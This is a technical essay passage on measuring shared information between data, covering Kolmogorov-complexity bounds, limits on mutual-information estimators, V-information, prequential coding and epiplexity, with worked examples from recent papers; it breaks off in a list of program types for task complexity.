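Let P be a computable distribution over pairs of strings, so that some program can calculate the probability of any pair to any accuracy, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest such program. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that the average of I(x:y) over pairs from P lies between

I(X;Y) - K(P) and I(X;Y) + 2K(P),

up to a constant.

The average of K(x) is at least the entropy H(X), because the shortest programs form a code in which no codeword begins another, and no such code has an average length below the entropy. The average exceeds H(X) by at most K(P), up to a constant, because a program can contain a description of P followed by a codeword of about log(1/P(x)) bits for x. The same bounds hold for K(y) and K(x,y) relative to H(Y) and H(X,Y). Since I(x:y) is K(x) + K(y) - K(x,y), its average minus the mutual information I(X;Y) is between -K(P) and 2K(P),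 up to a constant.

Suppose a source generates pairs of strings x and y, using 4,000 fair coin tosses for a block that both strings share and 6,000 separate tosses for the rest of each string. This distribution P has a short description, so K(P) is perhaps a few hundred bits. I(X;Y) is exactly 4,000 bits, and the average of I(x:y) is within several hundred bits of that.

A source that sends one of two fixed files, each a record of a million coin tosses, can make the two measures differ by almost a million bits. The difference can be this large because any program for P has to encode both files, which makes K(P) about two million bits. If the machine receives P as an input that doesn't count toward program length, the difference shrinks to a constant, and each file takes only about one bit to describe.

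Even for a simple source, the average may not describe any actual pair. Suppose a source sends two copies of the same random 10,000-bit string half the time and two independent random 10,000-bit strings the other half. I(X;Y) is 4,999 bits, but I(x:y) is almost always close to either 10,000 or 0. Shannon's quantity can therefore replace I(x:y) only for questions about the source.

### What a million samples can certify

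We don't know P for natural data and have only N pairs sampled from it. Ideally, an estimator would come with a guarantee that holds for any P, such as "the mutual information is at least 500 bits, with 99% confidence".

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no method can give such guarantees for large amounts of information. Suppose that, for every possible distribution, a method's output is at most the true I(X;Y) with probability at least 99%. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, the output is at most

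2 ln N + 5

with probability at least 96%. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For a million samples, the limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits, even if the true value is a million bits. Doubling the number of samples raises the limit by two bits, so certifying 1,000 bits would take about 10^149 samples.

To see why, suppose X is a million coin tosses and Y is a copy of X, so that I(X;Y) is a million bits. Another source also sends a string and its copy, but picks the string from a fixed list of 68 trillion strings that someone made in advance by tossing coins. For this source, I(X;Y) is only log(68 trillion), or about 46 bits.

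A million picks from the list have a less than 1% chance of including any string twice. If no string repeats, the sample looks exactly like a sample of fresh coin tosses, because the strings on the list were also made by coin tosses. So a method that overstates the information in the list source at most 1% of the time must report at most 46 bits on at least 98% of samples from the fresh source.

McAllester and Stratos's general proof does the same to any distribution with many possible outcomes. It keeps the most likely outcomes and spreads the remaining probability evenly over about 34N² others. The new distribution has about 68N² outcomes, which limits its entropy and therefore its mutual information. N samples will rarely contain any of the altered outcomes twice.

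This resembles Chaitin's theorem that a formal system can't prove large lower bounds on K. A predictor that knew the list could encode each string in 46 bits, and a sample can't rule out such a list. McAllester and Stratos compare lower bounds on entropy to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence", because a large one would show that no model, however capable, could predict the data much better.

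The theorem assumes nothing about the distribution, but some assumptions make estimation easier. If a variable has at most n possible values, about n/ln n samples are enough to estimate its entropy. *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information* (Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel, 2025) studies the easier task of deciding whether the mutual information is zero or at least a threshold ε. For variables with finitely many values, it determines how many samples this takes, up to logarithmic factors. These results don't help with articles or images, because the number of possible ones is far larger than any sample.

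### Scoring real pairs against shuffled ones

Many recent estimators train a neural network to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, in which each x is matched with the y of another pair. They are called variational estimators because they search over functions for the one that gives the highest lower bound on I(X;Y). One example, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), uses a bound due to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. For every bounded function f that assigns a score to a pair,

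I(X;Y) ≥ (average of f over real pairs) - ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs).

Some f makes the two sides as close as we like, so training adjusts the network to raise the right-hand side.

The average of e^f is hard to estimate because it can depend almost entirely on rare pairs. Suppose the network gives a score of 100 to every real pair and 0 to each of N = 10^6 shuffled pairs. The estimate is then 100 nats. But if one in a million of all possible shuffled pairs also scores 100, the true average of e^f is about e^100/10^6, and the bound is only 100 - 86.2 = 13.8 nats, which is ln N. A sample of a million shuffled pairs misses all of these rare pairs about 37% of the time, so an estimator with a guarantee has to allow for them.

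McAllester and Stratos turn this into a theorem about any method, even one that knows the distribution of real pairs exactly and needs samples only from the distribution Q of shuffled pairs. The method must bound the divergence between the two distributions, which is the average over real pairs of the logarithm of the ratio of a pair's probability under the real distribution to its probability under Q. If we change Q so that each draw has a 1/N chance of being a real pair, every real pair is at least 1/N times as likely under the changed Q as under the real distribution, so the divergence is at most ln N. But a sample of N draws from the changed Q often contains none of the added real pairs, and then it can't be distinguished from a sample of the original Q. A method that is reliable for the changed Q can therefore rarely report more than ln N for the original.

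The paper that introduced MINE claimed that the number of samples the method needs grows only polynomially. McAllester and Stratos traced this claim to a misused inequality, which was applied with the range of f when the variable being averaged is e^f. The number of samples therefore grows exponentially with the range of f.

Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) has to pick the real partner of x from a set of candidates, and its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates. MINE has no such ceiling but is unstable when the true mutual information is large. McAllester and Stratos tested both on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables, for which a formula gives the exact mutual information. They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 samples, so the ceiling for CPC was ln 128, or 4.85 nats.

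| True value, in nats | CPC | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

These are best cases, because McAllester and Stratos chose each estimator's settings to bring its final answer as close as possible to the true value.

### Subtracting two entropies

The last column of the table comes from McAllester and Stratos's own proposal, in which they give up any guarantee about the mutual information. They write I(X;Y) as H(X) - H(X|Y), train one model to predict x alone and another to predict x given y, and subtract the second model's average code length from the first's.

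Each of these averages is easy to measure. If a fixed model never uses more than 2,000 bits to encode an article, its average code length on a million new articles is within 3.3 bits of its true average, with 99% confidence. The true average is never below the entropy, so a million samples can give a reliable upper bound of hundreds of bits on an entropy. They cannot give a reliable lower bound above about 47 bits.

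As with file compressors, subtracting one upper bound from another can give an estimate that is too high or too low, and better models don't necessarily bring it closer to the true value.

The Gaussian test also favored this method, because the models that produced the column were Gaussian and could match the data exactly. A version with logistic distributions, which have a different shape, did almost as well (104.16 nats, where the true value was 106.29), but no family of models is known to be nearly right for real text.

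McAllester and Stratos also tried the method on text, with neural models that are weak by today's standards. The estimates were 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences paired with their German translations. For shuffled pairs, the estimates were -2.4 and -2.6 bits, close to the correct value of zero. These controls show that the method doesn't report much shared information where there is none, but they provide little evidence about whether 120 bits is right.

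### Fixing the predictors

Any estimate of Shannon mutual information has to allow for predictors that nobody has, such as one with the list of 68 trillion strings built in. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead fixes a family V of predictors, such as all linear models or all parameter settings of one neural network, and measures information by how well the best member of V can predict.

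A predictor f assigns probabilities to the possible values of y, either with the input x, written f[x], or without it, written f[∅]. The V-entropy is the lowest average code length that any predictor in V achieves:

H_V(Y) = lowest average of -log f[∅](y),

H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of -log f[x](y).

The V-information, or usable information, is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y|X).

The family must satisfy one condition, optional ignorance. If a predictor in V gives some set of probabilities for one input, V must also contain a predictor that gives those probabilities whatever the input. Seeing the input therefore can't raise the lowest code length, so I_V is never negative. It is zero if X and Y are independent. When V contains every possible predictor, I_V is Shannon mutual information. When V contains linear models that predict a Gaussian with a suitable fixed variance, I_V is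 the amount of variance that linear regression explains.

V-information can exceed Shannon mutual information, although *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) describes it as smaller. Suppose Y is either 100 zeros or 100 ones, with equal probability, and X is the first bit of Y. Shannon mutual information is one bit. Now let V contain only predictors that treat the bits of Y as independent of each other, whether or not they are given X. Without X, the best such predictor needs 100 bits to encode Y, 99 more than necessary. With X, it needs none, so the V-information is 100 bits, which includes the 99 bits wasted without X.

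### Why a limited family needs fewer samples

Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of V-information from N samples is close to the true value if V is not too flexible. Suppose no predictor in V ever gives a log-probability outside the range from -B to B. The error is then at most

4R + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

with probability at least 1 - 2δ. R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its log-probabilities can fit random plus and minus signs attached to the N samples. A family that can memorize the whole sample has a high R, so its good fit proves little. For many families, R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

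Xu and colleagues work out the full error bound for linear models whose inputs, outputs and weights all have length at most 1. With a million samples, the estimate has a 98% probability of being within 0.04 nats of the true value.

The list source is no longer a problem. If no predictor in V contains the list, the source has about the same V-entropy as fresh coin tosses, so an estimator doesn't need to tell the two apart. Rare outcomes also matter less. Missing an outcome that occurs once in a million draws can change a predictor's average code length by at most about 2B/10^6.

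This guarantee is weaker for the families people use in practice. A modern neural network can memorize a large sample, so its R may be too high for the bound to be informative. Training is also not guaranteed to find the best member of the family. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, explicitly assume that it does for large language models. The result then describes the models that training produced, which is often what the researcher wants to know.

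### Direction and processing

Like time-bounded complexity, V-information depends on direction, so I_V(X→Y) can differ from I_V(Y→X). If h is a one-way function and V contains all functions that run in polynomial time, X has much more V-information about h(X) than h(X) has about X.

Processing can also increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of predicting a label, such as a message's topic, from the message encrypted with RSA. For a family of ordinary language models, the encrypted message contains almost no usable information about the topic, but after decryption it may contain nearly everything there is to know about it. By contrast, processing never increases Shannon's mutual information, and I(x:y) obeys the conservation inequality.

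Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because much of machine learning consists of turning data into a form that simple predictors can use. An image of a cat contains the same Shannon information about its label before and after a neural network processes it, but a linear model can predict the label only from the processed version. Processing can't help when X and Y are independent, though. A message encrypted with a one-time pad has zero V-information about its topic, and so does anything computed from the encrypted message without the pad.

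Any comparison between inputs therefore depends on the family of predictors. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses V-information to compare what two neural networks have learned, partly because Shannon mutual information is hard to estimate. It finds that two internal representations can appear different under a restricted family and identical under a more flexible one.

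### Scoring one example

Kawin Ethayarajh and co-authors introduced a version for single examples in 2022. It uses two models, both trained on the same data. The model g learns to predict y without the input, and g' learns to predict it from x. The pointwise V-information of a pair is

PVI(x→y) = log g'[x](y) - log g[∅](y),

and its average over all pairs is the V-information.

The pointwise value is negative when the model predicts y better without the input. Suppose 40% of the reviews in a collection are negative, and g' gives a sarcastic negative review only a 5% chance of being negative. Its pointwise V-information is log(0.05/0.4), or -3 bits. The formula resembles the likelihood ratio for a single output, which uses a reference model fixed in advance. Here g and g' are fitted to the collection, so the same review can get a different score in another collection.

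Zhang and colleagues use V-information to look for shortcuts in datasets. In the SNLI dataset, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the language model T5 as the family, the sentence pairs contained 0.969 bits of usable information about the answer. When the researchers hid every word that didn't occur in both sentences, 0.289 bits remained. A model can thus get almost 30% of the usable information from the shared words alone, without comparing what the sentences mean. In a collection of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, a list of offensive words accounted for 0.563 of the 0.649 usable bits. Zhang and colleagues ignore anything under 0.01 bits, because estimates from finite data can be slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero.

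Frey and Ethayarajh applied the pointwise version to more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They wanted to know whether listings had become easier for AI shopping agents to act on after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, select or pass over each listing. They then trained an open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict that decision with and without the listing's text, separately for each period.

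Usable information about the decision rose by 0.143 bits after the release, more than 40% of the largest possible increase. The rise persisted with other prompts and models but did not appear in a comparison set of regulated text. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information people could use.

The data are observational, so they can't show that sellers were writing for machines on purpose. More usable information means that the text better predicts agents' decisions, including decisions to pass on a listing, not that agents select more listings.

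### How much of a document a summary keeps

In many AI systems, a small language model summarizes long documents and a larger one answers questions from the summaries. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much information the summaries keep about the documents, to find out which model should get more computing power.

The estimator needs only probabilities that language models already provide. For each summary, it divides the probability of the summary given its source document by the average probability of that summary given each of N documents, including the source. It then averages the logarithm of this ratio over all the summaries. The main experiments used N = 20, with 20 summaries per document.

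The average over N documents includes the one that was summarized, so the ratio can't exceed N and the estimate can't exceed ln N. With 20 documents the ceiling is 3.0 nats, or 4.3 bits. Summaries by the largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 models reached it on a set of 20 long patient histories, and summaries by models with only 3 billion parameters reached it on financial reports. He et al. call the estimator unbiased, but its average is too low whenever the true value is above the ceiling.

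An estimate near the ceiling means only that a summary could have come from just one of the 20 documents. A summary containing only the patient's name would score about as well as an excellent one. Raising the ceiling by one bit requires twice as many documents, and four times as many probabilities if each document still has 20 summaries.

In one of the main results, a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as much information per token as one with 1.5 billion. But its summaries were 4.6 times shorter, so the total information per summary was only about 1.2 times as high. Most of the improvement per token comes from shorter summaries, and measuring length doesn't require estimating information.

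On web pages, the larger model predicted the right answers better from summaries with more estimated information. The correlation between estimated information and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was -0.84. The larger summarizers also led to more correct answers. On the patient histories, enlarging the Qwen summarizer from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the model that answers the questions from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by only 12%.

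The estimates depended on the reference model. The smallest summarizers gave high probabilities to nonsense, so He and colleagues usually computed the probabilities with a separate proxy model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Switching among three proxies on the patient histories moved the curves of information against summarizer size up or down by a fixed amount. Comparisons between summarizers therefore came out the same with all three proxies, but the absolute number of bits in a summary remained undetermined.

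### What one half of a text tells about the other

*L2M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) tested Hilberg's law that the mutual information between the first and second halves of a passage keeps growing as a power of its length. It estimated this information on books published before 1919 and Wikipedia articles, using the difference of entropies with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, instead of models trained for the purpose. The estimate is the average number of bits that the first half saves in encoding the second.

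A language model assigns probabilities as if its input were the start of a text, but the second half of a passage often starts in the middle of a sentence. The model's code length for the second half alone is therefore too high. Chen and colleagues corrected the probabilities of the first two tokens with counts of token pairs from the data, but the correction mattered only for short passages. They also used another estimator, vCLUB, which avoids the problem by comparing the second half's code length after the right first half with its code length after a wrong one.

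Both estimators showed steady power-law growth over thousands of tokens. In further measurements with unequal parts, the fitted exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83, depending on the data, the split and the estimator. One fitted curve was 2.01·L^0.79 nats for a passage of L tokens, which gives about 470 nats (680 bits) at 1,000 tokens and grows by a factor of 1.73 each time the length doubles. McAllester and Stratos's theorem implies that certifying 680 bits without assumptions would take about 10^101 passages, so the result depends entirely on how well Llama models the text.

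Earlier estimates of the exponent vary widely with the method. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg found an exponent of about 0.5 from passages of up to 100 characters. A later study with general-purpose compressors reported about 0.95, which Chen and colleagues think is too high because compressors waste bits on long texts. A 2024 study that used MINE and a nearest-neighbour method found 0.82. But it also estimated that the first 50 tokens of a passage shared more information with the next 50 than with the next 150, which is impossible because the next 150 include the next 50.

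Here the choice of model affected the exponent as well as the height of the curve. DeepSeek V3 and the smaller Llama 3.1 70B gave lower estimates than the 405B model, and the gap was largest for long passages. Chen and colleagues conclude that the other two models capture long-range connections less well, and that even the 405B model probably understates the true exponent. They reason that predicting the second half from a long first half is harder than predicting it without the first half, so a model wastes more bits on the conditional prediction as passages get longer. This is plausible, but the error of a difference of entropies can have either sign, so a lower estimate is not necessarily worse.

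Their main conclusion requires only that the shared information grows with passage length, whatever the exact rate. A model that reads from left to right can use the first half of a passage to predict the second only through what it has stored. If the shared information keeps growing, a model with a fixed-size memory must eventually be unable to store all of it, and its predictions will fall short of the best possible. Transformers store something for every token they read, so their memory grows with the passage. Chen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known distribution. A transformer's errors stayed about the same as passages grew to 4,096 tokens. Small versions of Mamba, a model with a fixed-size memory, got worse, and Mamba needed to be much larger to keep up.

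## Estimating by training a model on the data

A pretrained language model may already have learned much of what two datasets contain, which makes it hard to measure how much one adds to the other. We can instead train a network from scratch and measure how quickly it learns. Prequential coding, which goes back to work by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984, turns the learning process into a lossless code. Blier and Ollivier (2018) applied it to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*.

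### A code that never sends the weights

Suppose a sender and a receiver have identical untrained networks. The sender cuts the data into batches and encodes the first one by arithmetic coding, using the network's probabilities. The receiver decodes it, and both train their copies on that batch in exactly the same way. The copies still match, so the sender can encode the second batch with the improved network, and so on. The total code length is the sum of the losses,

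L(x) = -log P_1(batch 1) - log P_2(batch 2) - ...,

where P_i is the network after training on all batches before batch i.

This is a valid code because each P_i depends only on data that the receiver already has. The receiver ends up with the trained network as well as the data, without the sender transmitting any weights. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) describes prequential coding as a single program that outputs both. The program consists of the training code, the random seed and the encoded batches, so K(x) is at most L(x) plus a constant.

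The two copies must make identical random choices, including the initial weights and any random changes to the data or the network during training. In practice researchers only need to add up the losses, without sending anything. Each loss must come from a batch the network hasn't trained on yet, since a batch it had memorized would take almost no bits to encode.

The alternative is to send the weights first and then the data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) describes an efficient version, the variational code, which treats the weights as random variables so that the sender doesn't have to send their exact values. The paper uses this code and the prequential code to measure how easily a small classifier can extract labels from a network's internal representation. Blier and Ollivier compared the two codes on the labels of MNIST, a set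 of handwritten digit images. The prequential code took 4,100 bits, about 2% of the uncompressed length and a sixth of the length of the variational code.

Retraining from scratch after every example would be far too slow, so researchers retrain only at certain points, for example after 1,000 examples, then 2,000, 4,000 and so on, up to half the data. Together, these runs process fewer examples than one run on the full dataset, if every run makes the same number of passes over its data. The code gets somewhat longer, because the network that encodes the last example has trained on only half the data.

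### What training on x saves on y

To estimate what x tells about y, we train the network on x and then encode y, continuing to train as we go. Let L(y|x) be the sum of the losses on y. The code length of x followed by y is L(x,y) = L(x) + L(y|x), so

L(x) + L(y) - L(x,y) = L(y) - L(y|x).

The two formulas for shared information therefore agree exactly, as long as x comes first in the joint code. For example, suppose y consists of four batches of 1,000 tokens, with these losses in bits per token:

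| Batch of y | Starting from an untrained network | After training on x | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 34 | 26 | 8 |

So L(y) is 34,000 bits, L(y|x) is 26,000 bits, and the estimate of the shared information is 8,000 bits.

If both texts are in English, much of this saving may come from spelling and grammar, which the network could have learned from any English text. That part belongs in an estimate of I(x:y), because the texts do share the English language, but it can hide a smaller connection between these particular texts. Starting both runs from a network trained on other English text removes most of the saving from shared English, but the result then depends on that pretrained model.

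Training on x can also make the network slower to learn y, so the saving is negative. The sender can use one extra bit to say whether to start from the network trained on x or the untrained one, so that L(y|x) never exceeds L(y) by more than a bit. Like the compressor estimates, the result can still be too high or too low.

### Architecture, optimizer, order and seed

In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), the receiver knows the learning algorithm in advance, including the architecture, the optimizer and the initialization scheme. These choices replace the universal machine, and changing any of them can change the result.

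To get a bound on K(x), the sender can try 1,024 combinations of settings and seeds, use the one that gives the shortest code and add 10 bits to name it. This doesn't work for the saving L(y) - L(y|x), because better settings may shorten one code more than the other. If different seeds change each code length by 500 bits, a saving of 8,000 bits is clear, but one of 200 bits could be due to chance. Several training runs for each of L(y) and L(y|x) would show how large this variation is.

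The estimate can depend heavily on the optimizer. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* tested a training objective that favoured a simple solution to an algorithmic task. That solution generalized well, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find it. A long code may therefore mean only that the optimizer missed a regularity the network could have represented.

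The estimate also depends on the order of the data. Finzi and colleagues cite studies in which networks predicted English text better from left to right than from right to left. Prequential estimates can therefore fail the conservation test, just as gzip's do.

### Separating structure from randomness

A prequential code mixes regularities that the network learns with details that stay unpredictable however long it trains. Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity in January 2026 to measure the information in the learned part.

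Let X be a random dataset and T a time limit. Consider every program P that can both compute the probability of a given dataset and draw samples within the limit. Let P* be the one that minimizes

|P| + average of log(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average number of bits that P* needs to encode the data.

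For example, suppose there are only four candidates for a dataset of 100 million bits:

| Program | Length, in bits | Data given the program, in bits | Fast enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 100 | 100 million | yes |
| Small model | 2 million | 90 million | yes |
| Large model | 15 million | 80 million | yes |
| Exact simulation | 5,000 | 70 million | no |

The small model has the lowest total, 92 million bits, so the epiplexity is 2 million bits and the time-bounded entropy is 90 million. If the time limit were long enough to run the simulation, the epiplexity would fall to 5,000 bits.

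Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program describes their distribution. A very repetitive dataset also has almost none. Like coin tosses, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has nearly maximal entropy and nearly constant epiplexity, although its K^t is small. Unlike epiplexity, V-information has no separate term for the length of the predictor.

Sophistication, an older measure of structure, is the length of the shortest model in a nearly optimal two-part description of a single string. By Chaitin's theorem, no formal system can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above some constant. Adding a time limit to the description makes the measure useless, because a short interpreter that runs any program and stops it at the limit can serve as the model for every string. Everything specific to the string then counts as data. Epiplexity avoids this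 because its program must compute the probability of a dataset, and such an interpreter has no fast way to do that.

Proving that data have high epiplexity is hard. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues show that some sources of n-bit strings have an epiplexity of at least a constant times log n, and log n is only about 20 for a million bits. Their estimates for real data are far larger, but those depend on what the networks happened to learn.

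### Two ways to estimate epiplexity

The quick estimate is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. In the table of losses for y, the untrained network's loss falls from 12 to 6 bits per token. If we take 6 as the final loss, the excess is 6, 3, 1 and 0 bits per token in the four batches, for a total of 10,000 bits. The area is near zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for simple data, because the loss falls almost at once.

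The argument for this estimate uses the symmetry of information. The prequential code describes both the data and the trained network, so subtracting the number of bits needed to describe the data given the network should leave the number needed to describe the network. However, Finzi and colleagues point out that the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound, and that the symmetry of information fails under time limits, so there may be no program of the estimated length that rebuilds the network quickly enough.

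A theorem in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports the same intuition in another way. It shows that regret, the number of bits a prequential code uses beyond what a model chosen in hindsight would need, is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights. That length is relative to the distribution of weights that the same algorithm produces on the same inputs, and is not the length of a program on a universal machine.

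The stricter estimate, requential coding, gives an explicit code for a network. The sender first trains a teacher network on the real data and saves copies along the way. A student network, which the sender and receiver both have, then trains on synthetic text sampled from these copies. The receiver doesn't need any particular text, only a fair sample from the teacher, and a technique called relative entropy coding takes advantage of this freedom. If D is the divergence between teacher and student at some step (the average log-ratio of their probabilities), the step costs about

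D + log(1 + D) + 4 bits.

For example, suppose the student gives four tokens a probability of 1/4 each, and the teacher gives two of them 1/2 each and the others zero. Encoding a particular token with the student's probabilities takes 2 bits, but the divergence is only 1 bit. The other bit is randomness that the teacher can't predict either, so it doesn't add to the code length. The logarithm and the 4 bits are negligible when each step covers a large batch.

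The total number of bits is the length of a program that rebuilds the student by repeating its training, so the program's running time is known. Computing this length takes 2 to 10 times as long as the quick estimate. The quick estimate is typically several times larger, but the two ranked datasets similarly in Finzi and colleagues' tests. The results depend on the transformer architecture, the optimizer and the settings the researchers tried.

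### Cellular automata and chess

Finzi and colleagues first tested the measure on cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and a rule determined each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Given a row, transformers had to predict the row 48 steps later. The dataset contained 100 million output tokens.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
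|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | chaotic | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | complex but partly predictable | medium | high |

There are only 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. All three outputs therefore have about the same K given the input rows, and the differences in the table come from what a network can learn with limited computation.

More computation can also reveal a simpler explanation. In another experiment with rule 54, one set of models predicted the state after 64 steps directly, and another wrote out 16 intermediate stages. With little computation, the direct models gave shorter descriptions, and their epiplexity grew as they learned more patterns. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the staged models suddenly gave shorter descriptions than the direct ones, and the epiplexity dropped, probably because the staged models had learned to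 apply the rule itself.

Hiding part of the input can raise epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues gave models sequences from random processes with eight symbols, along with all, part or none of the table of transition probabilities. Epiplexity was highest when the models got part of the table. Models given all of it only had to look up probabilities, and models given none of it only had to estimate them from the sequence. Models given part of it learned to do both, although the program that generated the data never estimates anything.

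The chess experiment changed only the order within each record. One version listed a game's moves and then its final position, and the other listed the position first. It is easy to work out the position from the moves but hard to do the reverse. Models with 1 million to 160 million parameters were each trained on 5 billion tokens of one version. With enough computation, the position-first version had both higher entropy and higher epiplexity, but with little computation the difference disappeared.

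The researchers then fine-tuned models with 10 million parameters on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The position-first model did about as well as the other on difficult chess puzzles and significantly better at judging which side was ahead, a task with nine possible answers. This fits with it having learned more about positions. But this is one comparison, and the position-first model's training also resembled the judging task more closely, since both start from a written position.

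In a comparison of natural data, using 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images, text had the most epiplexity and images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images counted as random. Epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information in all three datasets.

Published scaling laws allow a rough estimate for much larger datasets. Suppose the loss of a very large model after D training tokens is E + (D0/D)^β, where E, D0 and β are constants fitted to the type of data. The area above the final loss is then

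β/(1-β) · D0^β · D^(1-β).

With the constants for text, the estimate for a trillion tokens is about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. For 16-by-16 images, it is about 3 billion bits when each token is a pixel, and about 14 billion when a separate network first converts the image into more abstract tokens. The choice of tokens changes the estimate more than fourfold. These figures assume unlimited computation and use the quick method, so they could be several times too high.

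Finzi and colleagues also studied a method that selects training data by favouring sources on which the loss is falling fastest. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way on 125 billion tokens did better on later tests than one trained on the usual mixture, and the selected data had higher estimated epiplexity. The higher epiplexity is unsurprising, because data on which the loss keeps falling tend to have a large area under the loss curve.

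### Can computation create information?

By Levin's conservation law, applying a fixed program f to x can raise I(x:y) by at most a constant. Similarly, K(f(x)) is at most K(x) + K(f) plus a constant. But Finzi and colleagues prove that a pseudorandom generator that stretches k random bits to n bits raises time-bounded entropy by nearly n - k bits. Their experiments suggest that simple rules can also create epiplexity.

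These results concern different observers. The observer in Levin's theorem has unlimited time, so f(x) adds nothing it couldn't work out by running f on x or trying every possible seed. The observer in the definition of epiplexity must finish within the time limit. Suppose someone picks a thousand pairs of 300-digit primes and publishes a table of the products with their factors. The factors add almost nothing to K, because a short program can find them by trial division. For an observer that can't factor such numbers, they add about a million bits.

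AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind trained to play chess entirely against itself, is a similar case. The rules take a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short, so if the random choices in training came from a short seed, the finished network has a low K despite its tens of millions of parameters. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, which would make the network worthless, but no real computer can examine them all.

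A computation creates almost no new information for a time-limited observer if a short, fast program can undo it. The observer can encode the transformed data by undoing the transformation and using the model for the original data, which lengthens the total description by at most about the length of that program. Finzi and colleagues conclude that useful synthetic data should come from processes that are hard to reverse. The networks learned little from the output of Rule 15, which is easy to reverse.

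Computation also can't give either kind of observer facts that are independent of what the observer started with, such as the outcome of tomorrow's coin toss. Epiplexity doesn't distinguish between kinds of structure, so a dataset can have high epiplexity and still be useless for a particular task.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland argue for the theory without time limits. They start from the problem that data alone never determine a prediction. Suppose an unknown function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and we learn that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and equally many of them give each possible value of f(0). Guessing that f(0) = 0 requires a preference for some functions over others. Past success can't justify that preference, because the claim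 that it will keep succeeding is another prediction.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland use a universal predictor that averages the predictions of all programs, giving a program of l bits a weight of 2^-l. Programs can use background data q, such as everything the learner could download, without it counting toward their length. They prove that, up to a constant, the universal predictor's total loss on any data x exceeds that of any rival predictor with code p by at most the algorithmic mutual information between p and x, given q.

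In the proof, a universal predictor with free access to p does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant, and also giving it q adds at most another constant to its loss. The rival's advantage is therefore at most, up to a constant, the number of bits that p saves in encoding x when q is already available, which is the paper's definition of the mutual information. So a rival can win by 1,000 bits only if its code contains about 1,000 bits of information on x that q lacks, and no short program can reliably create such code from q.

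No predictor is optimal in this sense under a time limit. For any computable predictor, another takes about as long to run and confidently predicts the opposite, and on some data the first falls behind the second without limit. The universal predictor has an optimality guarantee, but it is uncomputable, and the guarantee ignores the computation needed to find the answer. Ebtekar and his co-authors leave time-limited versions of the theory to future work and cite the epiplexity paper as one attempt.

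Their theorem is the right tool for ruling out gains that no amount of computation could produce. To measure how much synthetic games or worked solutions would help a model that someone will actually train, the observer needs a time limit, because an unlimited observer would gain almost nothing from them.

### How many bits a pretrained model needs

The same coding method can measure how much a pretrained model has to learn to perform a new task. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task at performance δ as the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on it. The conditional version lets the program use a model's weights without counting them toward its length. The difference between the two complexities is the information the model contains about the task. It corresponds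 to K(z) - K(z|p), with the model in place of the prompt.

The shortest program is uncomputable, so the researchers looked for short ones of three types:

- A program can contain a compressed prompt.
- It can contain compressed training examples. The program decodes each batch with the model, trains the model on it and goes on to the next, which is prequential coding from a pretrained start.
- It can contain a small set of additional weights.

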